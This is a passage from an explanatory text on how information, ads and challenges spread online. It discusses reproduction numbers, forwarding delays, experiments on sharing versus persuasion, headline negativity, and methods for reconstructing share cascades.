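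### Slow and fast forwarders

Recipients who forwarded the message in these campaigns took 1.5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5 days. The fitted distribution implies that half forwarded it within about four hours, but one person waited 69 days. How long people waited was not correlated with how many recommendations they sent.

Uneven delays in forwarding affect how fast a campaign spreads without changing R. Iribarren and Moro show that these delays make a campaign grow faster when R is above 1 and die out more slowly when R is below 1.

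To see why, compare two groups of participants with the same average delay. In the first, everyone takes 1.5 days to bring in new people. In the second, nine people in ten take half a day and the rest take 10.5 days. The daily growth rate g satisfies

R × (average of exp(−g × delay)) = 1

With R = 1.2, g is about 0.12 for the first group and 0.19 for the second, so the number of new participants doubles every 5.7 days in the first and every 3.7 days in the second. The quick nine-tenths go through several rounds before the others act. They bring in 1.08 people per person on their own, which is enough for growth.

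When R is 0.5, the slow people matter more. If each group starts with 1,000 participants, about 8 new people join the first group in the seventh round, on day 10.5. In the second group, the quick chains have nearly died out by then, but the 100 slow people among the original 1,000 finally bring in 50 new ones, so a campaign that looked finished a few days earlier is still spreading.

*Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011) lists market trading, telephone calls and visits to web pages as other human activities with similarly uneven delays.

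Delays can also distort a measured conversion rate. After the first week of the financial services campaign, the estimated conversion rate for company emails was 6%, half the final figure. The company had sent most of those emails on day 7, and people who responded to them on weekdays took nearly four days on average. An organiser who compared the two sources that week would have underrated the company's emails.

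### Automatic broadcasts and personal invitations

In all these campaigns, researchers observed people without assigning them to different versions. Aral and Walker ran a randomised trial with a Facebook application for sharing opinions about films (*Creating Social Contagion Through Viral Product Design*, 2011). They recruited 9,687 users, mostly through advertisements, and tracked the application's spread among the users' 1.4 million friends for 44 days.

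The trial compared two ways for a product to spread. When a user reviewed a film or named a favourite, the application could automatically notify a random selection of that user's friends. Users could also send invitations to friends they chose, with an optional personal message. Aral and Walker randomly assigned 4,600 users to have only the notifications, 4,682 to have both features and 405 to have neither.

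| | Personal invitations | Automatic notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 160 | 69,980 |
| Friends who installed the application through the message | 16 | 666 |
| Installations per message | 10% | About 1% |
| Increase in friends' adoption rate for each extra message | 6% | 2% |

A personal invitation was about ten times as likely as a notification to lead to an installation. But users sent only one invitation for every 29 people who had the feature, while notifications required no effort beyond ordinary use. Notifications brought in about 40 times as many people in total. An optimiser would choose invitations if scored on conversion per message, but notifications if scored on total installations.

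The higher conversion rate for personal messages may partly reflect who received them, so it doesn't isolate how persuasive the messages were. Users could invite the friends who were keenest on films, while the application notified friends at random. If the application had made users send more invitations, they would soon have had to include less suitable friends, and the rate would probably have fallen.

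Comparing the groups captures effects that counting clicks misses. Friends of users with notifications adopted the application at a rate 246% higher than friends of users with neither notifications nor invitations. For friends of users with both, the rate was 344% above the same baseline, so invitations added 98 percentage points.

These percentages are uncertain because very few friends of the 405 control users installed the application. Based on the published standard error, the increase for notifications alone could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 575%. Even users with both features averaged only 0.10 friends who installed the application, so it was far from spreading by itself.

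The 16 installations from invitations also account for only part of the difference between the two main groups. Users with both features had about 0.03 more adopting friends each, or roughly 140 people in total. One likely reason is that they used the application more, which triggered more notifications. Aral and Walker think having friends on the application made people more active, in which case adoption and onward transmission would reinforce each other. No group had invitations without notifications, so the trial didn't measure how well invitations would do on their own.

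### Passing on and wearing

Researchers seldom find out whether people who pass something on have accepted it themselves. Jankowski, Bródka and Hamari (2016), in *A picture is worth a thousand words*, could do so in a Polish virtual world for teenagers. They released five avatars, which were costumes for players' characters. Players could get an avatar only from another player, and the system recorded whether they ever wore it and whether they gave it to others.

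Players passed on the two Halloween avatars by clicking on someone in the same virtual room. For the other three, they had to send a code in a private message to someone on their friends list. The players who passed one of the Halloween avatars to the most people won prizes.

| Avatar | Recipients | Wore it | Passed it on | Recipients per sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halloween | 1,449 | 17% | 27% | 3.7 |
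| Halloween, with prizes | 2,536 | 9.5% | 15% | 6.5 |
| Winter, basic quality | 300 | 35% | 34% | 2.9 |
| Anniversary, premium quality | 436 | 58% | 34% | 2.9 |
| Guy Fawkes mask, designed by players | 270 | 57% | 35% | 2.8 |

The avatar with prizes reached the most players, but the smallest share of them wore it. It was worn by 241 players, compared with 252 for the anniversary avatar, which reached about a sixth as many people. If the aim was to get people to wear an avatar, the extra sharing from the competition achieved very little.

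More players passed on each Halloween avatar than wore it. The one without prizes had 396 senders and 247 wearers, so at least 149 senders, or 38%, never wore it. These players passed on something they hadn't accepted, which the formula for S includes but the formula for R leaves out. Prizes can't explain their behaviour, since this avatar had none. Clicking on a neighbour took so little effort that players may have done it for fun.

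Quality seems to have affected whether recipients wore an avatar but not whether they shared it. Players sent the winter and anniversary avatars in the same way, and about 34% of recipients passed each one on. However, 58% of recipients wore the premium avatar and only 35% wore the basic one. The avatars also had different themes, so quality may not explain the whole gap.

The first Halloween avatar also shows how a final total can hide early growth. The number of players receiving it in each round rose from 24 to 102, 284 and 394, then fell to 266. The average number of new recipients per recipient therefore dropped from 4.3 to 0.7, but the formula based on totals gives 0.98.

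Jankowski and colleagues focused mainly on whether recipients could see the avatar. A player could pass one on while wearing it or something else.

| Avatar | Wore it, if the sender was wearing it | Wore it, if the sender wasn't | Passed it on, if the sender was wearing it | Passed it on, if the sender wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halloween | 31% | 16% | 41% | 27% |
| Halloween, with prizes | 18% | 8% | 25% | 14% |
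| Winter | 51% | 30% | 43% | 31% |
| Anniversary | 66% | 53% | 41% | 30% |
| Guy Fawkes mask | 66% | 47% | 42% | 27% |

Recipients were more likely to wear each of the five avatars, and to pass it on, if the sender was wearing it. After adjusting for the players' activity and connections, Jankowski and colleagues found that this visibility was significantly linked to wearing for all five and to passing on for all but the winter avatar.

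Senders decided what to wear, so these comparisons don't establish that visibility caused the difference. Players who received a visible avatar were already more active in the virtual world. Some probably asked for the avatar after seeing it on someone else, and players who ask for an avatar are likely to wear it. Separating the effect of seeing an avatar from the effect of wanting it would have required randomly choosing which recipients saw it before they received it.

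## Advertising and news studies that compare reach with persuasion

The avatar that came with prizes reached more players than any other, but few of them wore it. Companies that make video advertisements for sharing also risk reaching many people but persuading few, because they can count views far more easily than changes of mind. Tucker (2014) measured both for 396 campaigns in *The Reach and Persuasiveness of Viral Video Ads*.

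### Views and purchase intentions

The campaigns appeared on YouTube in 2010 and advertised consumer goods such as snacks, clothes and electronics. A media measurement company supplied the view counts, which ranged from 57 to almost 38 million. To measure persuasion, Tucker recruited about 60 people online for each campaign. A random half watched the campaign's ad, and the other half watched a placebo ad for an unrelated product. Both groups then said how likely they were to buy the campaign's product. This gave 24,367 usable responses.

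Watching an ad raised the share of people who said they were likely to buy by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Converting Tucker's coefficients at the same rate gives roughly 7.7 points for the less viewed half of the campaigns and 5.5 for the more viewed half. She estimates that ads were about 10% less persuasive for each extra million views.

That estimate is imprecise. In her main model, the plausible range is from about a tenth of the estimated decline to almost twice that decline. The study also can't show which ads worked, because with about 30 people in each group, the result for a single campaign has a standard error of about 13 points, twice the average effect.

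People were randomly assigned to watch each ad or not, so a difference in purchase intentions between the two groups is an effect of the ad. But which ads went viral was not randomized, so the link between views and persuasion is a correlation across campaigns, and something else may explain it. For instance, a famous brand may be able to buy more views, and its viewers may already have made up their minds about the product.

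Tucker ruled out some explanations of this kind. The pattern remained when she excluded people who had already seen or heard of the ad, and when she controlled for product type, ad length and campaign age. She had no data on what the ads cost to make. Settling the question would require releasing several versions of the same ad to similar audiences.

The view counts also include both views that the advertiser paid for, which depend on the number of seeds, and views that came from sharing. The four-factor formula keeps these separate. When Tucker counted only views of copies that other people posted, the relationship was similar but less certain.

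Persuasiveness is close to conversion (c), but Tucker required participants to watch the video and excluded anyone who didn't finish it. An ad so unpleasant that most people would normally switch it off after five seconds therefore didn't score lower for losing those viewers.

### Where more views stop paying

An ad that persuades a smaller share of a larger audience can still persuade more people in total. Tucker multiplied reach by persuasiveness and projected that total persuasion starts to fall at three to four million views, which 6% of the campaigns reached. She calls this a very rough calculation.

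The turning point depends heavily on how the 10% decline continues. If each million views removes a tenth of the original persuasiveness, total persuasion from V million views is proportional to V × (1 − 0.1V), which peaks at five million views. If each million removes a tenth of the remaining persuasiveness, the total is proportional to V × 0.9^V, which peaks at about 9.5 million.

| Views | Total persuasion, straight-line decline | Total persuasion, compound decline |
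|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 million | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 million | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 million | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 million | 0 | 3.5 |

Both versions fit the 10% figure, and the projection from Tucker's fitted model peaks earlier than either. Only about 24 campaigns had more than three million views, so there is little data on the part of the curve where the versions differ most.

The curve also compares different ads. By the model's estimate, the ads that reached six million views won fewer customers than the ads that stopped at four million because they were so much less persuasive. A single ad that goes from four million views to six million doesn't lose the customers it has already won.

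Below the turning point, ads with more views persuaded more people in total, even though they were less persuasive per viewer. On the straight-line version, an ad with two million views persuades 78% more people than one with a million. An advertiser who only pursued views would have done reasonably well in this range, provided the extra views were cheap.

### Outrageous ads and funny ads

The trade-off was weaker for some ads. Among ads with the same number of views, those with more comments were more persuasive. In 41% of campaigns, at least one of the top five comments under the ad named the product. Tucker found no significant decline in persuasiveness as views rose for these campaigns, but she did find one for the others.

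The estimated declines for the two groups differ by only about one standard error, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The result for the number of comments is stronger because Tucker tested it directly across all the campaigns.

She suggests that the cause is how the ads attracted attention. Participants rated each ad for how funny, outrageous and visually appealing it was. In a model that estimated views and persuasion together, more outrageous ads got more views but persuaded fewer people. Funnier ads got more views and were somewhat more persuasive, but both effects were only marginally significant.

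Outrageousness therefore works much like the provocative wording in the petition example. This evidence is weakened because the ratings and the purchase intentions came from the same survey. If a campaign happened to recruit viewers who disliked its ad, they might call it outrageous and also say they wouldn't buy the product.

### Making the product part of the story

If people remember the stunt and ignore the product, an advertiser could choose a stunt that depends on the product. Akpinar and Berger tested this idea in *Valuable Virality* (2017). They distinguish informative ads, which describe a product's features, from emotional ads, which use drama, mood or music. They divide emotional ads by whether the brand is integral to the story or could be replaced by almost any other.

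One experiment used three ads for an invented brand of hand soap, made by editing existing ads. In the informative ad, a woman and a child use the soap while the ad lists its benefits. In one emotional ad, foam fills the streets of a city centre. In the other, a giant slingshot throws people on a raft into a lake, which has little to do with soap. Each of 131 students watched one ad and said how willing they were to share it and how likely they were to buy the soap.

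The slingshot film might have been a worse advertisement, so a second experiment, with 140 students, used the same films for two products. Foam was integral to the soap ad but not the swimwear ad, while the slingshot was integral to the swimwear ad but not the soap ad. This experiment also measured behaviour. Before chatting online with a stranger, who was secretly working for the researchers, participants chose whether to send a link to the ad with their introduction.

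| Type of ad | Willingness to share, 1 to 7 (first experiment) | Likelihood of buying, 1 to 7 (first experiment) | Shared the link (second experiment) | Change in rating of the brand (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, product integral | 4.08 | 3.53 | 70% | +0.96 |
| Emotional, product not integral | 3.64 | 2.53 | 68% | +0.01 |
| Informative | 2.74 | 3.37 | 48% | +0.66 |

The ads with an unrelated stunt show that people can share an ad without being converted by it. More than two-thirds of their viewers passed on the link, but on average their opinion of the brand didn't change. The informative ads improved opinions, but fewer people shared them. The ads that made the product integral did well on both sharing and opinion.

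If an integral ad and an informative ad persuade equally well, but 70% of viewers share the first and 48% share the second, R is 46% higher for the integral ad. If the informative ad has R = 0.5, it reaches two people per seed, while the integral ad has R = 0.73 and reaches 3.7. These sharing rates are far higher than in ordinary life, because the experimenters put the link in front of people and asked. In Iribarren and Moro's campaigns, only 8.8% of recipients forwarded anything. With fewer than 50 students per type of ad, the true difference in sharing could be from about 3 to 41 percentage points.

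A third experiment, with 149 students, produced the same pattern and was also used to examine possible reasons for it. Students who saw an integral ad felt they knew more about the brand and found the ad less manipulative than those who saw an unrelated stunt, but both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

Real ads provide some support for the sharing half of the argument. Akpinar and Berger tracked 240 online video ads for six months after their release in June 2013. Emotional ads got more shares than informative ones, and emotional ads with an integral brand got no fewer shares than other emotional ads. Brand visibility was a separate factor from how integral the brand was. Ads that showed the brand longer or larger got fewer shares, mainly among the informative ones.

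So the trade-off that Tucker measured can vary, and it may partly reflect how advertisers usually work, since the brand was highly integral in only about 20% of the emotional ads. Advertisers may have been able to improve most of the others easily by making the brand more integral, which raises conversion without reducing shares. But the experiments used only two emotional films, and both products suited a spectacular story about water. An emotional story might be harder to write for a product such as car insurance.

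Akpinar and Berger also mention two well-known campaigns. Evian's "Roller Babies" drew more than 55 million views but had little effect on sales. The blender maker Blendtec showed its machine shredding an iPhone, and its sales rose 43% in the year the campaign began. A powerful blender is essential to Blendtec's story, while Evian's babies on roller skates could have advertised nearly any product. These are single cases, and sales can rise or fall for many other reasons.

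### Negative words and clicks

Studies of news rarely test whether readers believe an article. They mainly compare an earlier step, clicking on the headline (part of exposure), with a later one, sharing the story.

The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a website known for its clickbait headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million views.

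In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. On average, 139 of every 10,000 visitors clicked, and an additional negative word would have raised that to about 142.

A headline got about 3,800 views and 52 clicks on average. One negative word adds about one click, while chance alone would often shift the count by seven either way, so no editor could have noticed the effect in a single test. Selection could still have favoured negative headlines slightly over thousands of tests, even if no editor intended it.

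A headline's exact wording can affect its click rate much more than a single negative word does. One test compared four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons, and the best and worst were both gloomy. The best, which said that the girl's choice had "crushed" the writer, had a click rate of 1.10%. The worst, which called her words "incredibly troubling", had a click rate of 0.66%.

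Two research groups had analysed the Upworthy data separately and reached almost identical results before they merged their papers, according to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*. This agreement makes an error in the analysis less likely, but it doesn't rule out faults in the data. In a correction to their paper on the archive, Matias, Munger and colleagues have since warned that randomisation probably failed in 7,004 tests run between June 2013 and January 2014, or 22% of the total. The likely cause was caching, the storing of pages for reuse, according to the Upworthy Research Archive (2024), which discourages using those tests for research on cause and effect.

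Robertson and colleagues used data spanning that period. According to its *About the Archive* page, the archive's team checked the problem with the researchers behind six published studies and found that it had not materially affected any earlier findings. *TEA-Time* (2026), a paper on applying experimental results to other times, leaves out the suspect tests but doesn't retest the effect of negative words.

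### Do shares reward the same content as clicks?

Berger and Milkman (2012) studied which *New York Times* articles reached the newspaper's "most emailed" list. Positive articles were more likely to get there, as Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) recount in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*. Articles that stirred people up, including ones that made them angry, also did better than articles that made them sad.

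The next table compares the Upworthy results with what Robertson, Tucker, and Akpinar and Berger report from earlier research on sharing.

| Emotion or wording | Clicks on Upworthy headlines | Sharing in earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More | Less by email, but more in some studies of online content |
| Anger | No clear effect | More |
| Fear | Fewer | More |
| Moral language | Fewer | Wider spread on social media |

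Robertson and colleagues had expected fear and anger to raise clicks. They suggest that their results may differ from Berger and Milkman's because people click in private but share in public, where they have a reputation to protect and a group to show loyalty to. This is plausible, but the two studies are only loosely comparable because Robertson and colleagues counted words in headlines, Berger and Milkman looked at the emotions of whole articles, and the readers were different people.

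Public sharing doesn't always favour positive news, either. Watson and colleagues matched 95,282 articles from four British and American newspapers to posts that linked to them between 2019 and 2021. After controls for other features of the articles, negative ones got 91% more shares (98% more on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter). The gap was larger for articles about the political opponents of a newspaper's usual readers.

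The *New York Times* was one of the four, and its negative articles got more shares on both platforms. Its articles may therefore need a different tone to do well by email than in public posts, although the two studies are years apart. *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* cites research showing that people share negative content more with distant contacts and positive content more with close ones, which could explain the difference. But in the online studies by van Leeuwen and colleagues, people were more willing to share upsetting texts with a friend than with a stranger, so this explanation is doubtful.

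Newer evidence conflicts with Watson's result for Facebook. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) analysed about 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries, from 2020 to early 2024. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts. Shares did not differ significantly overall.

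The periods overlap, so timing can't explain much of the conflict. A likelier reason is that Watson and colleagues counted links that any user posted, while Talaga and colleagues counted what happened to posts on news organisations' own pages. An editor has already selected those posts, and the people who see them often follow the page. The two teams also identified negativity differently, one with a list of emotional words and the other with a language model trained on labelled posts. Neither study randomised anything, so an article about a massacre may differ from one about a festival in many ways besides tone.

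The emotions that lead people to click probably differ from those that lead them to share, but the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that people click on bad news and share good news. An editor who chose headlines by clicks alone could lose shares without noticing. For example, if a negative word brings in 2.3% more readers but makes each of them 4% less likely to share, the story gets about 2% fewer shares.

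Total shares, which both the "most emailed" list and Watson's counts reflect, can lead to the opposite mistake. If a headline attracts 10% more readers but each is 5% less likely to share, total shares still rise by 4.5%, and readers seem more willing to pass the story on. Separating the number of readers from their willingness to share requires shares per reader for different headlines on the same story. The Upworthy tests compared such headlines, but the archive gives only the number of people who saw each one and the number who clicked.

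## Reproduction numbers estimated from social media data

Researchers outside social media companies rarely know who saw a post or who persuaded whom. They often have only a daily count of posts or searches. They can estimate the reproduction number, R, from how fast that count grows if they know or assume how long each round of spread takes.

### From a growth rate to R

In the standard disease model, if a count grows at a daily rate g and each round takes T days on average, then

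R = 1 + g × T

Suppose posts of a joke double every day and a half, so g = 0.46. R is 1.46 if people take one day to pass the joke on, 1.92 if they take two and 2.39 if they take three. Early growth is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which R is right.

Kucharski estimated R and T together for four games that spread in the United Kingdom in 2014 and 2015. Players completed a task, posted evidence of it online and nominated friends to do the same. He had no count of players, so he used Google's daily index of searches for each game. Because the rules often gave people 24 hours to respond, he started with a T of about one day and let the fit change it if another value better matched the rise and fall in searches. The brackets give 95% ranges.

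| Game | R at the start | Days per round | Days to the peak in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neknomination (downing a drink) | 1.93 (1.57–2.35) | 2.04 (1.36–2.83) | 13.3 |
| No make-up selfie | 2.47 (1.92–3.14) | 1.70 (1.19–2.42) | 8.3 |
| Ice bucket challenge | 1.93 (1.63–2.36) | 1.99 (1.46–2.85) | 12.9 |
| First Facebook profile picture | 2.29 (1.70–3.22) | 0.94 (0.56–1.61) | 4.6 |

The model accounted for 52–70% of the variation in Australian searches when it used the British estimates, so the fit wasn't limited to one country. Ni and colleagues (2014), whom Kucharski cites, had traced the ice bucket challenge through nominations among 99 well-known people. They also found that a round of nominations took about two days, but estimated R at only 1.43.

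In the model, each game declines only because there are fewer new people left to nominate. The final-size equation with R = 1.93 implies that 78% of the population eventually plays, which would be about 50 million people in the United Kingdom. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) reports just over 17 million ice bucket videos on Facebook. Either the population in the model is a much smaller group of people who were willing to play, or the game faded for other reasons, such as boredom.

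Neknomination players typically nominated two or three people, so R = 1.93 also requires that 64–97% of nominees took part. Only 26% of invited friends joined the email campaign that van der Lans and colleagues studied. Nominees do have a reason to accept, since ignoring a friend's public challenge is more socially awkward than scrolling past a post. But if news coverage made searches grow faster than the game itself, the estimate of R would be too high.

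Kucharski calculates that a game starting with one player has a 48–60% chance of taking off. He says the number of new players each player brings in follows a Poisson distribution, but his formula, 1 − 1/R, fits the more uneven distribution used for the 1/Rⁿ rule in the first section. With a Poisson distribution, the chance is 78–89%.

### Growth without person-to-person spread

*The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic* (Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2020) applied the same reasoning to a news topic, which, unlike a nomination game, has no rule requiring one person to recruit another. The study used about 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments about COVID-19 from five platforms, from 1 January to 14 February 2020. It defined R as the number of people who start posting about the topic because of one person who already does.

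They fitted two models to the number of people posting. One describes the shape of the growth curve without specifying a mechanism, and the other is the disease model that Kucharski used. The table gives their 5–95% ranges.

| Platform | R from the growth-curve model | R from the disease model |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42–1.52 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.44–1.51 | 2.4–2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.56–1.70 | 3.2–3.5 |
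| Twitter | 1.65–2.06 | 4.0–5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.02–2.64 | 110–160 |

The two ranges don't overlap for any platform, so the choice of model affects the estimates more than the uncertainty within each model does. Cinelli and colleagues call the disease model's Instagram figure unrealistic because the number of people posting there jumped too abruptly for a model of gradual spread.

Both estimates assume that everyone who posted had picked up the topic from an earlier poster. But activity on all the platforms changed around 20 January, when the World Health Organization published its first report on the virus. Someone could hear about the virus on television and post about it without having seen anyone else's post.

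Growth caused entirely by news coverage can produce any estimate of R. If coverage doubles every three days, posts rise in proportion, and nobody influences anyone else, a researcher who assumes three days per round will get R = 1 + 0.231 × 3 = 1.69, although the true value is zero. The shape of the curve can sometimes reveal this. *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula* (2020) reports several peaks in online activity about COVID-19, whereas a standard epidemic has one.

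If researchers know who follows whom, they can estimate how much spread comes from outside the follower network. *Distinguishing between Topical and Non-topical Information Diffusion Mechanisms in Social Media* (Grabowicz, Ganguly and Gummadi, 2016) estimates this for 704 hashtags and 3,745 links on Twitter in 2009, before the site had personalised recommendations. Links spread about twice as intensely through outside sources as through the accounts people followed. Hashtags, which are of little use outside Twitter, spread about equally intensely through both.

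An R for a topic also does not measure conversion, because it counts both people who believed a rumour about COVID-19 and people who debunked it. Cinelli and colleagues compared sources on four platforms and found that posts linking to questionable sources grew in step with posts linking to reliable ones. The two kinds of source may have spread equally well from person to person, or the same events may have prompted both kinds of post.

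### Working out who shared from whom

A share tree, which links each share to the one that led to it, is better evidence than a count of shares, but platforms rarely supply a complete one. Twitter's data linked each official retweet to the original post, even if the person had seen it through a friend's retweet. Researchers therefore have to guess the missing links.

A bad estimation method can make R far too high. In *Characterizing Social Cascades in Flickr*, Cha, Mislove and colleagues (2008) studied Flickr, a photo site where users could mark pictures as favourites for their contacts to see. They estimated R by counting how many contacts of a picture's first fan later became fans of it, and got values from 1 to 190. With an R of 190, three rounds of spread would produce 6.9 million fans, more than twice the number of users in the network.

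The first fan got credit for every contact who later liked the photo, even if that contact had also seen it on other people's lists. In 65% of the cases that Cha and colleagues attributed to contacts, the new fan had at least two contacts who already liked the photo. They also studied only about 1,000 popular photos out of more than 11 million, so they excluded nearly all the photos that failed to spread.

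In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) assigned each share to a single parent, using 1.2 billion Twitter posts that linked to news, videos, pictures and petitions. If a post credited another user, they treated that user as the parent. Otherwise, of the accounts the poster followed, they chose the one that had shared the link most recently. When they tested this second rule on official retweets, where they could check the answer, it was right 79% of the time. They estimated that the whole procedure was about 95% accurate.

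*Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) argues that nobody can verify such methods, because the true trees are unknown. It also reports that reconstructing the trees significantly changes which users appear influential on Twitter and Bluesky.

The problem also arises in networks of AI agents. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) covers an archive of posts by agents on the site MoltBook. It treats posts that share a phrase of two to five words as one cascade, with the earliest post as the seed. Agents running on similar language models may well produce the same two-word phrase without having read each other's posts, so some of these cascades could be coincidences.

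### Broadcasts

Goel and colleagues found an average of 1.3 posts per cascade, including the original. The total-reach formula then gives R = 1 − 1/1.3 = 0.23. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts.

A post can get 100 reposts because 100 people repost it directly from one famous account, or because each person passes it on to the next. To tell these cases apart, Goel and colleagues defined structural virality as the average number of steps between two posts in the tree of reposts. It is 1.98 if all 100 reposts come directly from the original and 34 if they form a single chain.

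Even among cascades with more than 10,000 posts, the median structural virality of pictures and videos was below 3. The median for petitions was between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge audiences post them. Size and structural virality were almost unrelated for pictures, videos and petitions, and only weakly related for news, so a cascade that reached a large audience usually included a large broadcast. Growth curves couldn't be used to distinguish viral cascades from broadcasts, since the most and least viral cascades that Goel and colleagues plotted had almost the same curve.

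They then simulated posts on a network of 25 million users whose follower counts ranged from ten to a million. The simulation that best matched the Twitter data averaged about 0.5 reposts per post, so even the largest cascades didn't require an R above 1. If the number of reposts had followed a Poisson distribution with the same average, a cascade of 100 would have occurred less than once in ten billion posts. Large cascades were far more common in the simulations because a post occasionally reached a user with an enormous following.

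Broadcasts, like StopTheNRA's mailing, make the average of e hard to measure. Suppose 9,999 people each reach ten others when they share, and one person reaches a million. The average is 110. A researcher who samples 100 of them will miss the person who reaches a million 99% of the time and conclude that e is 10. If k × c × t is 0.005, the estimate of R will be 0.05 instead of 0.55.

### Busy feeds

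Multiplying correct averages can still give the wrong R, as in the example of the horror fans. Someone who follows hundreds of accounts receives more posts than someone who follows ten, and is less likely to notice any particular one. *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (Hodas and Lerman, 2013) found that such users responded less to any single item on both Twitter and Digg, a site where people voted for news stories. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (Lerman, 2016) describes an experiment on the effect of position, in which items at the top of a list of 100 got three to five times as much attention as items much lower down.

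Suppose half of a platform's users follow ten accounts and half follow 190. The average user follows 100 accounts, so the average account has 100 followers. Light users, who follow ten, repost 2% of the posts that arrive in their feeds, and heavy users repost 0.2%. The average user therefore reposts 1.1%, and multiplying the averages gives

R = 100 × 0.011 = 1.1

But heavy users receive 95% of all deliveries. Of the 100 feeds that a typical post reaches, five belong to light users and 95 to heavy users, so

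R = 5 × 0.02 + 95 × 0.002 = 0.29

The post fades, although we would expect it to spread if we looked only at the averages. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two factors. Here the covariance is −0.81, and it is negative because the people who receive the most respond the least.

Measuring responses per delivery instead of per user gives the correct R. The rate across all deliveries is 0.29%, so R = 100 × 0.0029 = 0.29. Strictly, the mistake is treating deliveries as exposure, since e counts only people who notice a post. Researchers are likely to make this mistake because platform data usually show which feeds a post reached, not who noticed it.

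The example assumes that heavy and light users have the same number of followers. If heavy users also have 190 followers and light users have 10, a repost by a heavy user reaches many more people. The table compares the cases.

| Followers | Everyone reposts 1.1% | Heavy users repost less |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for everyone | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 190 for heavy users, 10 for light users | 1.99 | 0.37 |

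The 1.99 illustrates why epidemiologists worry about well-connected people, who are more likely to catch a disease and can give it to more people. Cha and colleagues used a formula that accounts for this effect on Flickr, where users had 14.7 contacts on average but the number varied extremely between users. By that formula, R reaches 1 when 0.14% of contacts adopt a photo, compared with 6.8% if everyone had the same number of contacts. But Hodas and Lerman's results contradict the formula's assumption that well-connected users respond as often as everyone else.

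Lerman argues that so little content spreads widely because busy users respond more weakly to it. The most popular story in the Digg data, about Michael Jackson's death, reached about 5% of active users, and most front-page stories reached less than 0.1%.

### Repeated exposure

So far, each exposure has had an independent chance of converting someone. In complex contagion, that chance depends on how many others the person has already seen adopt something. Grabowicz and colleagues, drawing on Centola (2010) and on Centola and Macy, describe complex contagion as typical of new, risky or controversial ideas, which people may hesitate to adopt after seeing only one friend do so. They also cite Romero and colleagues (2011), who found that repeated exposure increased the use of political hashtags more than the use of catchphrases.

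In complex contagion, R depends on how many people are already sharing. Suppose nobody adopts a cause after seeing it once, half of those who see it at least twice adopt it, and each sharer reaches ten people at random.

| Sharers | People they can reach | Number who see it at least twice | New converts | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 47 | 23 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,642 | 1,321 | 1.32 |
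| 100 | 1,000 | 264 | 132 | 1.32 |

A test with a few seeds would suggest that the cause can't spread, even though 1,000 seeds, or 100 within a community of 1,000, would start it growing. Under the simple model, an organiser has no such reason to concentrate seeds.

Evidence for complex contagion online is hard to interpret. When researchers plot the chance of reposting against the number of exposures, the average curve often rises and then flattens or falls. Lerman argues that this shape comes from averaging light and heavy users together.

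The two groups from the earlier example can produce such a curve even if each exposure has an independent effect. Suppose half of the people who have seen a post once are light users, so the average response rate is 1.1%. Among those who have seen it twice, 40% are light users and the average rate is 1.8%. Only heavy users follow enough accounts to see it five times, and their response rate is 1.0%. The average falls after the second exposure, although both groups become more likely to respond with every exposure.

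When Hodas and Lerman accounted for how visible each post was, more exposures always made a response more likely. On Twitter, each retweet put a link back at the top of followers' feeds, giving them another chance to notice it. On Digg, further votes didn't move a story, but a badge showed how many friends had voted for it, and people were considerably more likely to vote when that number was higher. Repeated exposure can therefore increase responses just by making a post more visible, but people also respond to evidence that their friends approve.

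State and Adamic, in *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement*, studied a case where approval from friends probably mattered more. In March 2013, three million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign to support same-sex marriage. Most had seen several friends do so first, which State and Adamic consider consistent with complex contagion. This alone is weak evidence, because when a change is this popular, many people who would have made it anyway will see several friends make it first.

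### True and false news at the same size

Earlier research had found that true and false news formed cascades with different structures on Twitter. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) showed that this difference disappears when one compares only cascades of equal size. If a true story and a false story each reach 100 people, their cascades look alike (Stanford News, 2021). The differences between the cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions remain after the same matching.

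A branching process can show why cascade size matters so much. Suppose the number of shares each post directly leads to follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. In a cascade of exactly three posts, either the original leads directly to both of the others, or each post leads to the next.

Probability of a broadcast = ½ × R² × exp(−3R)

Probability of a chain = R² × exp(−3R)

A chain is twice as likely as a broadcast for every value of R. At any other size, the mix of shapes is also independent of R. Two stories that differ only in R will produce cascades of different sizes, but their cascades of equal size will have the same mix of shapes. Comparing the stories without matching cascades by size would show deeper cascades for the one with the higher R, which might suggest that the two spread in different ways.

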